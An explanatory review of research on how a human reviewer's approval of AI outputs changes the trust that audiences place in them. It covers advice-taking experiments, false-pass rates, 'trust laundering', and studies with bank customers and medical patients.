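# How human approval of AI outputs affects the trust others place in them

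## What a human sign-off can tell the people who rely on it

Much of what AI systems produce reaches its users after another person has approved it. For example, an editor may have passed a news story, a doctor confirmed a diagnosis, or a lawyer signed a brief. A sign-off is a person's stated approval of an AI output, visible to someone who will rely on the output. The person who gives it is the endorser, or the reviewer when the subject is the checking itself. The audience is anyone who relies on the approved output without repeating the check, such as a member of the public or an overseer. An overseer is a person or body responsible for an AI system, who often sees only other people's approvals, not the raw outputs.

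The checking behind a sign-off may remove errors, and the statement of approval may raise the audience's trust. These effects may differ in size. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from AI systems that organizations provide, distinguishes measures that improve the information before users see it, such as human review, from labels and disclaimers, which mainly change how users respond. A sign-off belongs in both categories, since it combines a review with a label that users see.

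Suppose a scientist asks an AI tool for a script to clean a dataset and run a statistical test, then tells a co-author, "I checked it." The co-author still needs to know what she checked and how often a reviewer like her misses errors. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed 527 written accounts in which researchers described one occasion of using AI for programming and how they had judged the result. The researcher ran the code in 52.8% of the accounts, used automated tests in 3%, and had another person review the code in 2%. Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing, and scientists often write code because they don't know what the right answer looks like.

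Asking how sure the scientist is would not help the co-author much. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they reported, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. They reported their checks from memory and may have done more than they wrote down, so the figures could understate the checking. Still, the co-author has even less information than O'Brien and colleagues had.

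Knowing what the scientist checked (her procedure) does not establish how often she misses errors (her performance). Blanchard and colleagues draw the same distinction for users of AI, between trying to verify an answer and succeeding, since a person can check carefully and still miss the error. Performance matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on an approved output. The relevant number is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves, but audiences hardly ever learn it.

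### Measuring how far people follow advice

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how much one person relies on another's judgment, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge," answers a question of quantity, such as the distance between two cities. An advisor's answer then appears, usually on a computer screen, and often the experimenter has composed it. The judge may now revise, and is responsible for the final answer. Because the judge has already committed to a number, the experimenter can see how far the advice moved it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

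weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first guesses 400 km, hears 600 km from the advisor and settles on 460 km, the judge has moved 60 of the 200 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

When two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the experiments and found that judges usually discount advice, giving their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, and that this generally makes them less accurate. They typically give the advice a weight between 0.3 and 0.4. In the example, if the true distance is 560 km, the judge has cut an error of 160 km to 100 km. Averaging would have cut it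 to 60 km.

Why people do this is less clear. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014), a thesis that Bonaccio supervised, sets out the competing explanations. Judges may discount advice because they can inspect their own reasons but not the advisor's, because they anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, or because they think their own ideas are better. If missing reasons cause the discounting, a reviewer who explains what she checked should get more weight than one who only writes "approved", which gives the audience no reasons. If people just prefer their own ideas, her explanation will do little.

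People discount advice by weighing it against an opinion they already hold. A reader of an approved news story or a patient with an approved diagnosis often has no such opinion, so we can't assume they will be skeptical of the sign-off. In experiments on taking advice, Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. If the same is true of sign-offs, the people who rely most on an approved output are those least able to notice that it is wrong.

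People also take advice for reasons other than believing it is accurate. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants different amounts of training on a task and then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help outright. Everyone took more from advisors with more experience than themselves. Participants also took advice to share responsibility. A manager who follows an approved recommendation so that someone else will share the blame is relying on the sign-off, but may have no view about the reviewer's false-pass rate.

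The method is easy to apply to AI advice. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) used the research on human advisors to organize the findings on AI advisors, and report that perceived competence makes people seek advice from either kind. But they write about AI advising a person directly, and a sign-off adds a third party. To isolate the sign-off's effect, an experimenter has to show the same AI advice to two groups, one with the approval and one without, and compare how much weight each group gives the advice.

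Even a clean difference in weights would not show whether the advice deserved the weight, which matters most. If the true distance in the example had been 380 km, the judge's move from 400 to 460 would have quadrupled the error, but the weight of advice would still be 0.3. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) shows the same problem with AI advice. Students estimated what proportion of a news article a human, rather than a machine, had written, and then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, fellow participants or experts in linguistics. They gave ChatGPT and the linguists more weight than their peers. Relying on advice did not in itself make them more accurate; their accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good.

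The measure can also miss an effect altogether. The paper *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that advice which largely agrees with a person's first opinion barely changes their estimate but can still raise their confidence. Many sign-offs probably work like this. A reader finds an AI answer plausible, sees that a professional has approved it, and stops looking into it. Her answer has not changed, so a measure based on estimates registers almost no effect.

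### Cues about the source

A sign-off is usually a name, a title or a logo, with little information about the review itself. Psychologists have long known that this can be enough to change minds. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested its effect by keeping the text the same and changing the name under it.

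Their participants, Yale history students, read short articles on four disputed topics of the day. One article asked whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy. The students filled in questionnaires five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later.

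The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for the trusted sources and 81.5% for the distrusted ones. But the trusted sources changed more opinions. The net rate of opinion change, meaning moves toward the article's position minus moves away from it, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The main analysis included only 61 students, and the results varied widely by topic. The gap was 36 points on submarines, while the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive on the future of movie theaters.

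After four weeks, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which almost closed the gap. Hovland and Weiss suggest that this "sleeper effect" occurred because the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. If the same thing happens with AI outputs, a reader may go on believing a claim long after they stop connecting it with the person who approved it, or with a warning that nobody had approved it.

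The experiment had no version of the articles without a named source, so, as the paper acknowledges, its results could not show whether the reputable names raised acceptance or the disreputable ones lowered it. The missing comparison is the one that matters for sign-offs, because the alternative to an approved AI output is usually an unapproved one, and seldom one attributed to a disreputable source such as *Pravda*.

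Credibility is also a limited guide because it reflects a reviewer's general expertise and honesty, while a false-pass rate depends on the reviewer, the particular check, the kind of output and the time available. A skilled, honest physician who has forty seconds per case may still approve a large share of the faulty outputs.

People can also trust an output merely because they associate it with someone or something they already trust. This is called trust transfer. Stewart (2003) studied it with hyperlinks in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*. A link from one website to another made people more likely to think that the two organizations did business together and were similar. Those perceptions increased trust in the linked site, which increased people's intention to buy from it. A picture of a building, suggesting that the company had a physical store, also increased their intention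 to buy.

*An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) follows the same method closely and describes it in more detail. Participants shopping for a laptop visit the site of a computing magazine that people tend to trust and the site of a vendor they have never heard of. Some see a link between the two sites, labeling the other company a partner or an advertiser, and others see no link. In a pretest with 114 people, either kind of link made the two organizations seem more involved with each other, and the partner label had a slightly larger effect than the advertiser label. The more involved they seemed, the more people trusted the vendor, though the effect was modest. Perceived similarity, which had mattered in the earlier experiment, made no difference to trust here.

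The link had to convey very little for trust to transfer. An advertising link may mean only that the vendor paid for it, which implies nothing about the laptops. In the same way, a hospital's logo above a chat window could lead people to trust the answers as they would a doctor's, even though no doctor has read them. Stewart and Zhang also raised the possibility that a link with an unknown company would lower trust in the known one. An endorser who believes this has a reason to be careful about what she approves.

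Credentials and logos are cues about a source, and people do not always use them. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two routes by which a message persuades people. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, which they do when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the matter through. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's credentials. A sign-off exists largely because its audience lacks the time or knowledge to evaluate the output, so relying on it is reasonable, provided it carries information about the output.

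People who attend to the message can still judge it badly, too. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults health advice labeled as coming from a licensed nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They also varied whether the advice was intuitive. For chest discomfort, the intuitive version sent the patient straight to emergency care, and the counterintuitive one recommended treatment for acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Both versions were accurate. Participants found the nurse's advice more credible than either AI's, but intuitiveness mattered about as much as the source and sometimes more, particularly when the stakes were high. Participants were in a sense responding to the content, but they rated correct advice as less credible because it sounded odd.

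Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source of the advice. Outside an experiment, plenty of people never notice the source label, so its effect there may well be smaller.

### What approval does to the error rate

How much information a sign-off carries can be calculated. Suppose an AI's outputs are right 90% of the time, and a reviewer approves 98% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are right, and the reviewer approves 882 of those. The false-pass rate determines how many of the 100 wrong outputs the reviewer also approves.

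| False-pass rate | Wrong outputs approved | All outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 902 | 2.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 942 | 6.4% |
| 98% | 98 | 980 | 10% |

At a false-pass rate of 20%, the review removes most of the errors, and at 60% it removes some. At 98%, the reviewer passes wrong outputs as often as right ones, so an approved output is no more likely to be right than an unreviewed one.

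In general, if the AI is right with probability p, and the reviewer passes a share c of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of approved outputs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pc]

The same result is easier to remember as odds. Before review, there is one wrong output for every nine right ones. Approval multiplies those odds by f/c, which is about one fifth when f is 20% and c is 98%. When f equals c, approval leaves the odds unchanged.

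A reviewer can reject many outputs without making the approved ones more reliable. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects half at random will approve about 450 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, so 10% of the approved outputs will still be wrong. Approval makes an output more likely to be right only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

An overseer who sees only approvals cannot work this out from the approval rate, because the same rate can be a cause for alarm or a good result. The worst reviewer in the table approves 98% of outputs. A careful reviewer, who passes 98% of correct outputs, would have the same approval rate if the AI never made a mistake.

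The share of approved outputs that are wrong depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. When the best reviewer in the table checks an AI that is right only 70% of the time, 8% of the approved outputs are wrong. That figure falls to 0.6% when the middling reviewer, who passes 60% of errors, checks an AI that is right 99% of the time. People who know their reviewer well can therefore still badly misjudge the outputs she approves if someone changes the AI.

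The false-pass rate rises when reviewers accept the machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. Adding a second reviewer lowers the rate less than one might hope if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### Trust laundering and its opposite

Now suppose an audience believes it has the reviewer who passes 20% of errors, but it actually has the one who passes 98%. It expects about 22 wrong outputs in every 1,000 that carry the sign-off but gets 100, more than four times as many.

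That gap is trust laundering, in which a sign-off raises an audience's trust by more than the review raised the output's reliability. If the audience knew that the raw AI was wrong 10% of the time, the sign-off lowered the error rate the audience expected by 7.8 percentage points, but the review didn't lower the actual rate, so all of the added trust was unearned. Laundering can also be partial. If the reviewer had passed 60% of errors, the review would have lowered the error rate by 3.6 points, and the audience would have overestimated the reduction by 4.2 points.

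A sign-off can mislead people even when no one is at fault. For example, a scientist who has run a script might truthfully tell her co-author that she checked it, while the co-author assumes she did a different kind of check.

The standard for judging these effects is calibrated reliance, which means relying on an output as much as its actual reliability warrants. O'Brien and colleagues note that research on automation aims for this rather than for the greatest possible trust. Laundering and poor calibration usually occur together, but not always. Suppose an audience believes an AI errs 30% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, and a worthless sign-off persuades it that approved outputs are wrong 10% of the time. The audience's belief is now correct, but only by luck. The sign-off has still laundered trust, because the review did nothing to justify that trust. If the AI gets worse, this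 reviewer will keep approving its outputs, and the audience will have no reason to change its mind.

A study of sign-offs has to measure how much the approval changed the audience's trust and how much they trusted the outputs afterward. It also has to measure how much the review reduced errors and how many remained. A finding that people trust approved outputs more could mean that the approval gave the outputs unwarranted credibility, that people's trust now perfectly matches the outputs' reliability, or that people still trust the outputs too little.

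Suppose the reviewer does pass only 20% of errors, but the audience has grown cynical and treats her approvals as meaningless. It expects 10% of the approved outputs to be wrong, but only 2.2% are. If it refuses to use anything with an expected error rate above 5%, it rejects 882 right outputs to avoid 20 wrong ones. Rejecting right outputs is called under-reliance. Under the same rule, the trusting audience with the worthless reviewer over-relies, accepting 98 wrong outputs because it expects an error rate of 2.2%. Both audiences misjudge the error rate by 7.8 percentage points. Cynicism can also discourage careful review, which takes longer than careless review but earns no more trust if audiences discount every sign-off equally.

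Experiments differ on whether people more often rely on advice too little or too much. The experiments on discounting might suggest too little, since people give advice less weight than it deserves. But an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which people began by overestimating their advisors' accuracy and failed to correct this because they gave too little weight to evidence against their first impression. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can overrate an advisor and still prefer her own opinion. An audience with no view on the diagnosis or the proof has no opinion of its own to prefer, but it still overrates the advisor.

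In the same research, people who received accurate expectations about each advisor at the outset no longer showed the optimistic bias. This is encouraging because a false-pass rate could give an audience such an expectation. It is also far more specific than the notices audiences get now. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors have weak and mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they took its diagnostic advice. Information about where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence for it is limited.

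Without such information, audiences would have to learn about reviewers from experience. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) treats the formation of advisors' reputations as central, alongside discounting. Such a reputation depends on people finding out how the advice turned out. The co-author with the approved script will learn the scientist's false-pass rate only if the wrong results are discovered, and neither of them has much reason to look for errors when the script runs without error messages.

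## Bank customers given AI advice that a banker had approved

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of human approval in an experiment with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans, which pay interest if the borrower repays but can cost investors their whole investment if not. The researchers first had bankers revise an AI's advice about such loans, then tested how far customers followed the advice.

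### What the bankers added

The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. It estimated the chance of default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans held back for testing. The researchers converted each estimate into one of the bank's seven risk ratings and a recommendation on whether to invest.

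In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a pool of 24. They rated each loan's risk and made a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating (but not its recommendation) and did both again. The bankers had the final say, so they could change the advice as well as approve it. They earned ten euros for each correct recommendation among two picked at random. They spent about a minute on each loan.

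The AI influenced the bankers, but they didn't simply copy it. Their agreement with its recommendations rose from about 58% before they saw its ratings to 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 27 bankers, the study could have missed a small benefit or harm, but it gave customers no reason to trust the bankers' recommendations more than the AI's.

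Customers later saw advice on ten loans. For each loan, the researchers used the advice that bankers working with the AI had given most often, and presented it as coming from one banker. This advice was right on seven of the ten loans, the same number as the AI's recommendations, because the bankers had corrected one of the AI's three mistakes but had also overruled it on one loan where it was right. They had let the AI's other two mistakes through.

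### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches. Each customer had 100 euros per loan to invest or keep. Customers decided on all ten loans, then saw the advice and decided again. At least one participant in ten would be paid according to one of their decisions. The researchers left out seven customers who gave the same answers throughout.

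Of the remaining 130 people, 45 were told that their advice came from an AI, and 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group but were told only about the banker.

Because the bankers had changed some of the advice, the fairest comparison uses the four loans on which their recommendation and risk rating were identical to the AI's. These figures show how often customers' decisions on those loans matched the recommendation:

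| Stated source | Before seeing the advice | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker working with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Customers' agreement with the recommendations showed no net increase when the advice came from the AI, but rose by almost 14 points when the same advice came from a banker. After adjusting for customers' first decisions, age and other differences, Yang and colleagues estimated the banker's effect at 13.6 points on these four loans and 15.5 points on all ten.

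The estimate for all ten loans still depends almost entirely on the four where both groups saw identical advice, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. The analysis gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. On the other six loans, the two groups always saw different advice, so those baselines absorb any difference between the groups.

The AI-only result may also be dated, because few customers in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, would have been used to asking an AI for advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI recommendations to 400 South Korean employees choosing a hypothetical pension portfolio. 81% of the employees revised their choices, and 95% of those who did moved toward the recommendation, typically about halfway. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. The experiment had no human-approved version, so a banker's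 approval might still have increased the advice's influence.

### Comfort or competence

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement worked mainly as an emotional cue, on the peripheral route to persuasion, and that customers were not responding to a belief that the advice was better.

They begin from the two groups whose advice came from a banker. If customers valued the combination of human and machine, they should have followed the banker with an AI more than the banker alone. They did not. The estimate was 5.4 points in the other direction, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. (Patients often discount medical advice when they learn that AI was involved; a discount of that size here would have been hard to detect.)

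This result counts against a bonus for teamwork, but there is a simpler possible explanation: customers may have thought that bankers know a lot about loans. In that case, they would follow a banker's advice with or without an AI because they thought the advice was good.

The researchers found that the banker's effect was larger on riskier loans, at 21.3 points against 9.4 on safer ones. They interpret this as a sign of emotion, since people are thought to rely more on peripheral cues when they are uncertain. But the margins of error overlap, and the comparison depends on the loans with identical advice, of which only two were risky and two were safe. The advice was to avoid both risky loans and invest in both safe ones, so customers may instead have taken a banker's warning more seriously than a banker's encouragement.

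The descriptions of the advisers differed, too. Customers in the AI-only group read that the AI had identified 70% of defaulting borrowers in a test. Those with a banker and an AI read the same figure, but they were also told that the banker could add expertise to give a "more accurate" assessment and had no financial incentive to mislead them. These additions gave customers reasons to expect better advice, though the first stage had found no gain in accuracy.

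A 2024 online follow-up experiment fixed much of this. All participants received the bankers' advice on the same ten loans, with shorter and more similar descriptions, and read that their adviser was right about 70% of the time. The 43 participants with a banker and an AI followed 71% of the recommendations, and the 44 with an AI alone followed 65%. The adjusted difference was 7.1 percentage points, about half the effect at the bank, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect was smaller online.

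Before learning the 70% figure, participants guessed how accurate each kind of adviser would be. On average they expected 65% from a banker, 69% from an AI and 76% from a banker working with an AI. Adjusting for these expectations barely changed the result, and participants favored the banker even after reading that both sources were equally accurate. If they believed the figure, this is the best evidence that something other than expected accuracy influenced their preference.

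The evidence that emotion explains the banker's effect is weaker. Participants rated how comfortable and content they felt relying on their adviser, which the researchers call emotional trust. A banker's involvement increased emotional trust among participants who had been unsure of their own decisions. But accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of it unexplained. People may also feel comfortable with an adviser because they think the advice is good.

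The study measured the rival explanation, belief in the adviser's competence, poorly. Answers to the three questions about it were so weakly related that the researchers dropped one question. Even so, across all participants, the banker's involvement raised this belief about as much as it raised emotional trust, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Other research suggests that a human label can change people's beliefs about the quality of advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate written advice that varied in style and stated source. In an exploratory analysis, participants rated AI-style advice higher, both for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation, when it was labelled as coming from an expert than when it had no label. Both differences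 were a little under half a standard deviation. However, the label presented the expert as the source of the advice, not as someone who had approved it, and participants made no real financial decisions.

What a bank should tell its customers depends on why they follow AI advice more when a banker has approved it. If they overestimate how much the banker's review improves the advice, giving them the true accuracy figures could correct this, but if the banker mostly reassures them about a hard decision, they may follow approved advice more even when they know the figures.

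### When following more advice helps

Every recommendation was right on the four loans with identical advice, so following the banker more could only improve customers' decisions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the banker also made customers more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Yang and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong advice.

The online experiment could have answered this, because everyone in it got the same advice. The banker's effect was clear only on the six riskier loans (8.9 points), and the advice was wrong on three of those. On the four safer loans, where the advice was always right, the estimated effect was 3.7 points, but the true effect could have been zero. The banker probably led people to follow some of the wrong advice more, but the whole increase could have come from the three riskier loans with correct advice.

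Suppose a banker's name makes customers follow an extra 100 recommendations in every 1,000, close to the 11-point difference in the table, and that it does so equally for right and wrong advice. With a choice between investing and not investing, a customer who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. If the advice is right 70% of the time, 70 of the 100 changed decisions go from wrong to right and 30 go from right to wrong, so customers make 40 more good decisions. If the advice is right half the time, they gain nothing. If it is right 30% of the time, they make 40 more bad decisions. With p as the share of advice that is right,

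change in right decisions = extra recommendations followed × (2p − 1)

In an experiment with no human endorser, a cue led people to follow more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. Seeing these raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, though this rise was not statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behavior would have made people slightly less accurate.

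The number of right decisions also doesn't show how much each one was worth. Yang and colleagues report that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved than with the AI alone. That estimate again depends on the four loans where the advice was right. It was also calculated on a logarithmic scale, which gives very heavy weight to losing the whole 100 euros. About eight fewer total losses per 100 decisions would be enough to produce the 45% figure, and would save customers an average of roughly eight euros per loan.

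The advice was right seven times out of ten, but it did not raise customers' average payoff. Across all three groups, their first decisions were worth an average of 115 euros per loan, and their decisions after the advice were worth 111. By the paper's payoff formula, a customer who followed every recommendation would have averaged about 107 euros per loan with the AI's advice and 111 with the bankers'. The AI had advised against two loans that more than doubled the investor's money, and the bankers repeated one of those warnings. With only ten loans, this was partly bad luck, and cautious advice can be worth having even when it lowers returns somewhat.

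If we measure trust by reliance, this was trust laundering, because the banker's involvement made customers rely more on the advice although the review had not detectably made it more reliable. The added reliance happened to improve decisions on the four loans that can be compared, because customers had been rejecting good advice. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop could equally lead people to rely on bad advice, and they recommend that firms keep monitoring its quality.

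Yang says in an HEC Paris press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage." A bank can gain that advantage even if its banker spends only a minute on each loan. A more careful review would cost the bank more and might not make the advice any more persuasive.

### When the AI checks the adviser

The bank's customers did not find out which recommendations were wrong before making their final decisions. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do see a mistake, but they had an AI check a human's work instead of a human checking an AI's. In their online simulation at Colorado State University, 77 participants played students planning their courses with an academic adviser.

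Each of the five versions had 11 to 18 participants. In one, the adviser produced a correct schedule without AI. In two others, an AI monitored the adviser automatically and either confirmed the schedule or caught a mistake. In the last two, the adviser asked the AI to check the schedule, and the AI either confirmed it or found a mistake. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted the adviser less when a mistake surfaced, even though the AI had corrected it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser's expertise at 6.36 when the adviser worked alone without error, 5.58 when automatic monitoring caught a mistake, and 4.99 when the adviser asked for a check that found one. Only the 4.99 rating was significantly lower than the 6.36. Participants were also less willing to use an adviser again if a check the adviser had asked for found a mistake than if it found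 nothing or the adviser had worked alone. Trust in the AI, and in the adviser and AI as a team, did not differ significantly between the versions.

When the check found mistakes, advisers lost more trust if they had asked for it than if it had been imposed on them, but the difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Asking for a check that found nothing did the adviser no detectable harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that asking may look like a lack of competence, and they favor automatic checks partly for this reason. If asking does reduce trust, advisers would have a reason not to ask.

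The AI in this study never made a mistake, so nobody had a reason to trust it less. The experiment doesn't show whom bank customers would trust less if the AI got a loan wrong and the banker approved its advice.

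## Patients told that a doctor stands behind AI advice

The savings bank's customers followed AI advice more when a banker had approved it, and patients say they want their doctors to check AI output too. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 Australians about AI-written summaries of medical consultations that patients could reread at home. 88% agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed the summary first, and 3.3% disagreed. 90.9% wanted clinicians to remain responsible for the accuracy of the AI's output.

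In experiments, people often trust identical medical advice less when told it comes from a doctor and an AI than when told it comes from a doctor alone. In one pair of experiments with more than 2,000 people, participants trusted advice attributed to an AI and a doctor no more than advice attributed to an AI alone.

Patients have a reason to want the review, because even when they find a summary clear and warm, they can't tell whether it omits something. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to compare two short summaries of one consultation without telling them who had written which. About 71% preferred the AI's summary to a general practitioner's, and only 54% correctly identified the AI's. But 76% agreed that AI tools may leave out or misrepresent important information. The researchers did not ask how many errors people expected the doctor to catch, so the 88% figure shows that patients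 want a sign-off but not how much trust it would add.

### Three labels for the same advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, came closer to measuring that. Their participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, each a question and one reply, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same replies, but the researchers told one group that a doctor had written them, another that an AI had, and a third that they came from both. In the second of the two studies, they told the third group that the replies came from an AI-supported chatbot and were "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor."

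The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated replies labeled as a doctor's as more reliable than those labeled as an AI's by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than those labeled as joint by 0.29. With a gap of that size, a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. The gaps in empathy ratings were almost the same, but the label did not affect how easy people found the replies to understand.

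The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. It also measured participants' willingness to follow the advice, which was lower under both labels that mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

The most important comparison for a sign-off is between the AI alone and the AI with a doctor, and their ratings for reliability and empathy did not detectably differ. The first study could have missed a small benefit from the doctor's involvement, but probably not one larger than about 0.15 standard deviations, half the advantage of a doctor working alone. The label therefore added little or no trust, so a careless sign-off would gain little unearned trust and a careful reviewer would get almost no credit.

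The researchers drafted the replies with ChatGPT, and a physician then edited them, added information and checked their accuracy. The joint label was therefore accurate for all participants, and those who saw only the doctor label trusted the replies more because of a false description. But since everyone read the same checked advice, the experiments cannot show which group's trust best matched the quality of the advice.

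Ratings also do not show what patients would do. The second study did record one action. At the end, participants could save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. In the doctor group 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the joint group, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Saving the link may only reflect curiosity, and curious people may still ignore a medical chatbot's advice.

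People sometimes act on a preference for humans. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered participants a free stress diagnosis. When a human clinician would make the diagnosis, 40% enrolled, compared with 26% when a computer with the same stated accuracy would make it. The experiment did not offer a computer diagnosis checked by a clinician.

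### Adding a doctor to AI, or AI to a doctor

Much of the conflict between surveys and experiments comes from their different starting points. The Australian survey started with an AI summary and asked about adding a doctor. Earlier surveys made the same kind of comparison. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites one in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening but only 41% would accept AI on its own. Similarly, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, includes a German trial in which prostate cancer patients trusted AI more if a physician controlled it.

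Many experiments compare a doctor alone with a doctor who uses AI. A patient can, without contradiction, prefer a doctor alone to a doctor with AI, and a doctor with AI to AI alone. Such a patient would rate an AI-assisted doctor lower in these experiments but welcome a doctor's review of AI advice in a survey.

Reis, Reis and Kunde, who had earlier tested the labels on medical advice, next studied how using AI affects a doctor's reputation. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. The advertisement either did not mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment.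 Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic.

The effects were fairly small, and ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI use. Even administrative AI lowered ratings of competence, which is odd because software for paperwork need not affect a diagnosis. Participants may have taken any mention of AI as a sign of the kind of doctor this was, perhaps one with less time for patients.

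Chen and Cui found a larger effect among 1,762 American adults, who read about a "Doctor M" with average experience and expertise. Their intention to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI and 0.63 when it said the doctor used none. It fell to 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. The main estimate, a drop of 0.25, compares the two groups told of AI use with the two that weren't, so it partly reflects the appeal of a doctor who rejects AI. Compared with only the group whose description didn't mention AI, the drop was about 0.18. The descriptions gave ChatGPT as the example of AI, and participants in the June 2024 survey may have objected more to a doctor consulting a general chatbot than to one using a validated medical tool.

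Patients in focus groups have been more relaxed about doctors using AI. Participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a good sign that the doctor was keeping up with new technology. They had often known that doctor for years, while people in the experiments had only one sentence about a stranger, so a mention of AI may have affected their opinions much more than it would in a real clinic.

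The different starting points do not explain everything, because the 2024 experiments made both comparisons and found that adding a doctor to AI had no detectable effect. One possible reason for the remaining difference is that a survey question about review draws attention to the unreviewed alternative, whereas each participant in the experiments saw only one label and had nothing to compare it with. The wording may also matter, because people may still see the advice as a chatbot's when told that a doctor revises its answers, but as a doctor's when told that the doctor uses a chatbot. Reis and colleagues point to earlier work in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision.

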